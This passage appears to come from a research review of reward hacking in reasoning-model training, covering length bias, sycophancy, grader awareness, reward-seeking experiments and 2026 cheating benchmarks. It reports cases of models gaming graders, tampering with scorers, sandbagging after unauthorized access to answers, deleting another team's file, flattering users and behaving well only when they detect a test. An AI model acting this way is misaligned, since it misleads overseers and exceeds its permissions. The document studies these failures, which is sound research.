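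Evaluators can also correct for length after training. The method in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusts a chat benchmark on which a judge compares each answer with a baseline model's. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. The corrected score is the predicted win rate without the length effect. Leaving out the instruction, the regression is:

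log-odds of winning = a + b · (length difference)

Suppose an assistant wins 60% of comparisons (log-odds of 0.41) and its answers are typically 100 words longer than the baseline's. If, in the regression, 100 extra words add 0.50 to the log-odds, then at equal length the log-odds would be −0.09, a win rate of about 48%. The assistant's lead would therefore be due entirely to its longer answers.

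The length correction is imperfect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shows that one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% when it was simply asked for shorter or longer answers. The regression also adjusts for the number of words but not the number of claims, so a policy that fits more unsupported claims into the same length would keep its advantage.

Correcting the reward during training is harder. When Singhal and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward, training failed on two of the three datasets. On the third, the trained model's answers were still longer than the starting model's, and judges preferred the answers from standard training.

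### Thoughts can lengthen for other reasons

A reward model that favors long answers doesn't directly reward long thoughts, because its input doesn't include them. Thoughts can still grow because of how the training algorithm distributes the reward. GRPO, the algorithm in the main paired runs by Bhaskar and colleagues, normally divides each output's update by its length L, the number of tokens in the thought and answer together. Each token's update is therefore weighted by A/L, where A is how far the output scored above or below its group's average.

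*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies the resulting bias. If two equally bad outputs (A = −1) have 500 and 2,000 tokens, each token gets a push of −0.002 in the shorter one and −0.0005 in the longer one. Training discourages the long failure less, so unsuccessful outputs tend to get longer. Among successful outputs, shorter ones get a stronger push per token. Many implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, have the same bias.

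The size and direction of the effect depend on the details of training. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 school mathematics problems grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average under GRPO, while right answers stayed at about 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, where good and bad outputs roughly balance. In GSPO, a related algorithm, good outputs dominate the updates and responses tend to get shorter. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains that DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group rather than by each output's own length, so a token's influence on the update doesn't depend on the length of its own output.

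Those experiments used mathematics problems, but the same division applies when the score comes from a reward model. Growth in a thinking policy's total output is therefore not evidence that the policy is exploiting a preference for length, and researchers need to measure the answer's length separately.

### Which exploits take planning

Policies learn to write longer answers from the score alone, without planning. In the paired runs by Bhaskar and colleagues, answers grew about equally with and without thinking. Packing an answer with claims requires knowledge of the subject but no plan for the particular reader. Using a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of a dozen samples can produce such answers.

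Defending a wrong answer convincingly looks more like a planned exploit than padding does, but the 7-billion-parameter policies trained by Wen and colleagues learned to mislead raters by trial and error, without thinking first. Thinking might still help a policy learn this sooner. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking places concealing errors and manipulating a judge at a more advanced level than padding, because at that level the policy treats the evaluator as something to manipulate.

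Tailoring an argument to a particular reader requires working out what will convince that person, but the benefit seems small, at least in politics. In the 2025 experiments, giving models information about the reader increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than 1 point. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

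A policy also has less to adapt to with a reward model than with a human audience, because the same model scores every response. Training can therefore teach the policy what the model generally scores highly, without any deliberate analysis. Planning is more useful when the most effective flattery depends on the prompt, for example when a user has stated an opinion. The sycophancy tests examined this situation and found that reasoning reduced agreement with the user in some models and increased it in others.

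The evidence therefore supports only half of the idea that reasoning helps mainly with exploits that need planning. As the idea predicts, reasoning seems to help policies little in exploiting length. But there is no good evidence yet that it makes them more persuasive, and in the one direct comparison it made two of three models less persuasive. The courtroom experiment could be a fairer test if researchers trained one policy with reasoning and one without, and gave each juror a different background that the policies could read. If planning matters, the reasoning policy should have a larger advantage with varied jurors than with identical ones.

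## What developers report from training and deployment

Companies carry out most of the largest training runs and publish little about what goes wrong in them. The few public accounts cover far larger policies and longer reasoning than the academic experiments. They can show that reasoning policies exploit their graders, but they seldom show whether reasoning causes the exploitation, because they rarely include a matched run without it.

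### DeepSeek-R1's preference stage

A supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* gives the most relevant account, describing what DeepSeek's developers call reward hacking. As they trained a reasoning policy against their helpfulness reward model, the reward rose while the policy's results on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell.

This looks like overoptimization, but Codeforces is an odd choice of gold reward because the helpfulness reward model was trained on answers to non-reasoning prompts and wasn't built to measure programming. The fall in Codeforces performance may mean that the policy was exploiting the reward model's errors, or only that it was losing a skill this reward didn't maintain. The thinking policies trained by Bhaskar and colleagues lost points on a knowledge test, and that loss is similarly ambiguous. Human ratings of DeepSeek's chat answers at the same points in training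 would help show which explanation is right.

In the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training continues. For this reason, the developers limited preference rewards to the last 400 steps. They call scaling up reinforcement learning an open challenge for tasks that lack a reliable reward, such as writing.

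The step limit was probably more important than the KL penalty. DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. A penalty applied this way discourages the policy from moving far between replacements, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can move over the whole training run.

Even so, the model changed a good deal in its final stage of reinforcement learning, which combined preference rewards with fixed checks.

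| Benchmark | Before the final stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts) | 66.9 | 63.7 |

Programming improved this time, so the developers evidently stopped training before the damage they had seen in the supplement's run. The two chat scores are harder to interpret because DeepSeek's judge used the Arena-Hard prompt format to label the reward model's training data. The reward model therefore learned from verdicts reached in much the same way as the benchmark's, and part of the 17-point rise could be a better fit to that style of grading.

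Human votes suggest that people liked the finished model's answers. A week after its release, DeepSeek-R1 tied for first place on Chatbot Arena with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model, in a ranking that adjusts for style features such as length and formatting. That ranking doesn't include the model from before the final stage, so it can't show how much the preference rewards contributed.

Other developers of reasoning models have described precautions more often than failures. For example, NVIDIA used a larger reward model, and Reflection AI regularly collected new human judgements. NVIDIA's RLHF stage ran for about twice as many steps as DeepSeek's. Steps in two different recipes aren't equivalent, but the contrast suggests that no fixed number of steps is safe or unsafe for a reasoning policy. The quality of the reward model probably matters at least as much as the number of steps.

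### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model involved GPT-4o, which answered ChatGPT users without a separate stage of reasoning. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release, and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

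According to those accounts, the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen without any single reward being badly wrong. Suppose the main reward takes 1 point off a flattering answer, while user ratings add 1.5 points. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.5 points. At 50%, flattery raises it by 0.25 points. Above 40%, training reinforces the flattery it had been suppressing. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its weights.

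OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. The new version did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers at the time, which was much the same thing the new reward measured.

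The episode counts against the simple claim that reasoning causes this kind of exploitation, because a policy that answered without reasoning first became sycophantic after an ordinary update whose reward favored sycophancy. But OpenAI did not train a reasoning model on the same mixture of rewards. Such a model might have become sycophantic sooner, or in ways the expert testers would not have noticed. It might also have resisted sycophancy on factual questions, as most models did in the tests that switched reasoning on and off.

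### Thoughts about the grader

Reasoning models can write about their graders before answering, which GPT-4o had little room to do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects examples from several developers. Anthropic found that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check, then fitted their output to it. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

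These examples support the first premise of the planning argument, that a policy can form a plan around its grader. They don't show how often such plans change the outcome. Written reasoning is also an incomplete record. Anthropic monitored Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

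Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5 come closer to showing cause and effect. Unwritten reasoning about graders became more common during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell, so some of the reward depended on that representation. This supports the idea that policies learn to predict graders, but it weakens the link with visible thinking, because a model might do some of the predicting without writing anything down.

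### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so a model that pursues the grader's reward behaves like one that follows the developer's intent. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research changed models' beliefs about the grader to tell the two apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior changes with those beliefs.

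Researchers had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, set in a fictional world. In one version, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership demands finishing the task at any cost. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set of documents and gave both copies the same test. The documents described what the grader rewarded and what the leadership demanded, but never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

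The researchers could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. They also needed a party that opposed the grader, because in early trials without one, models told that one party liked a certain coding style tended to assume that others liked it too. When the grader and the leadership want opposite things, a model that serves the leadership moves in the opposite direction from one that serves the grader.

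The models were checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In the main honesty test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. The table shows how often the models broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

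| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second for the early checkpoint, and nearly 70 times as high for the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

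The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not create its dishonesty. Its behavior stayed roughly the same when it learned that the grader rewarded completion, but the copy that learned the grader rewarded honesty mostly kept its word. A developer who tested only that copy would have seen a fairly honest model.

Højmark and colleagues also looked at harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested the grader's influence on these choices against that of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, using four checkpoints and 14 tests. On average, the grader's influence grew during training relative to each of the other three, while their influence relative to one another changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short programming problems but uncertain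 on a set of realistic programming exercises.

The method has passed some checks. The researchers trained three models to please a known party, and the measurement correctly identified that party in most cases. It failed for the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers then applied the measurement to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks until the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model.

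### Training time and thinking time

This study compares models with different amounts of reinforcement learning. It doesn't vary how long a model may reason, and every checkpoint reasoned before acting. Later checkpoints might follow the grader more because they reason for longer, which gives them more chances to recall what it rewards.

Højmark and colleagues tested that possibility on ten of the coding-style tests. They sorted the outputs into five groups by length of reasoning and compared checkpoints within each group. The late checkpoint still favored the grader more than the early one did, so longer reasoning doesn't account for the trend. This is some evidence against the amount of reasoning driving reward-seeking. The evidence is indirect because the models set the length of their own reasoning and may have reasoned longest on particular kinds of problem.

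The content of the reasoning did change. In the group with the longest reasoning, about 11% of the late checkpoint's outputs mentioned the preferences taught by the documents, compared with about 1% of the early checkpoint's. The grader's influence still grew when the researchers kept only outputs that recalled these preferences correctly, though very few of the early checkpoint's outputs did. Training may therefore affect the content of a model's reasoning more than its length.

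The grader in the documents scores code during training on tasks with checkable results. It isn't a reward model trained on human preferences, which models exploit in different ways. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the programming settings they tested. They suggest that a chat model trained on human feedback might be most aware of rewards in conversation, where flattery would be the obvious exploit.

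The method used by Højmark and colleagues could test whether thinking makes a policy more responsive to the reward model. Researchers could take two policies trained alike except for thinking and make two copies of each. They could use documents to teach one copy that the reward model rewards agreement while users want frankness, and teach the other the reverse. An earlier experiment, which Højmark and colleagues cite, used similar documents to teach models what reward models score highly, and the models then behaved accordingly.

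A 2025 forum post, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, likewise attributes cheating by reasoning models mainly to reinforcement learning. It argues that such training can make models more persistent and inventive, and may lead them to consider how developers evaluate them. It notes that most public examples come from programming. In one set of tests, the evaluation group METR found attempts at cheating in 1% to 2% of o3's runs. The post proposes comparing reasoning models with the models they were built from, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, though the models in each pair differ in training as well as in reasoning.

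### Less cheating in the newest models

If more reinforcement learning always made models more inclined to cheat, the newest models should cheat the most. This seemed plausible until the summer of 2026. In June, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating it had yet seen in a public model in its standard set-up. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

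Results from the end of the year look different. On December 1, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of whether agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

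OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The table shows some of Gray Swan's scores, including more from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), alongside results from a second benchmark. The second benchmark's results come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* by the forum writer peralice (2026).

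| Model | Cheating, Gray Swan | Cheating, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | about 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | about 30% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | – |

The two Claude models tie on one test and differ threefold on the other, so no single figure describes how much a model cheats. Rates still vary widely across companies, from under 1% to over 60%. Leading models now generally reason before they act, and if all five here do, the presence of reasoning can't explain that spread.

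Gray Swan's scores compare rival companies' models, but showing that one company's models have improved requires comparing its older and newer models. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. In an environment that peralice built to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%.

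### Better training or better guesses about the test

One explanation for the decline is better-targeted training. OpenAI credits changes ranging from the mix of pre-training data to how it grades answers during reinforcement learning. If the grader stops rewarding a shortcut, training no longer reinforces it, so the model should cheat less whether or not there are signs that its work will be checked.

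The other explanation is that models have become better at predicting what evaluators will grade. A model can behave honestly only because it recognizes that its honesty is being tested. The late o3 checkpoint did something similar when it learned that its grader rewarded honesty. In its GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment tests can establish. The newsletter Transformer raised the same concern when Astra came out and reported that OpenAI found the model much harder to monitor than its predecessors.

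In a small experiment, peralice added one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The cheating rate hardly changed in Fable 5.1, going from 57% to 53%, but fell from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2.

If Fable 5.2 were simply no longer inclined to cheat, adding one sentence about testing should have made little difference. A more innocent explanation is that the sentence also hints that conduct matters in this task, and a model that is better at inferring what people want might respond to that hint. The drop from 57% to 34% happened without the added sentence, although Fable 5.2 may have treated the task as a possible test anyway.

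The low scores may also leave out cheating that graders overlook. In runs that graders had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 misdescribed its solutions, giving slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. When peralice first read these runs, they thought the graders had marked them by mistake. The model also exploited weaknesses in a public programming task that wasn't designed as a trap. These findings come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

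The two explanations lead to different expectations in at least three kinds of test.

| Test | If training is better aimed | If models predict the grading better |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the model that its grader rewards completion at any cost | Cheating stays rare | Cheating rises sharply |
| Suppress the model's internal sense of being tested | Cheating stays rare | Cheating rises |
| Search earlier runs again with stronger detectors | Few new cases | Many new cases |

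The first test would repeat the o3 experiment on a current model. It is probably the most informative because it changes the belief itself, but it could fail if the model detected that the belief was implanted, a risk that Højmark and colleagues expect to grow as models become more capable. The second test is also imperfect because changing a model's internal activity can affect more than the intended concept. The third avoids both problems but can only find cheating that a detector flags. If both explanations are partly true, cheating would rise in the first two tests but stay below the level of older models.

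The tests behind the December figures don't measure flattery, padding or persuasive wording. Developers can reduce cheating on programming tasks by fixing a checker, but they can't remove a reward model's preference for agreement by changing a single line of code. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8% therefore doesn't show how far it would exploit a learned reward model.
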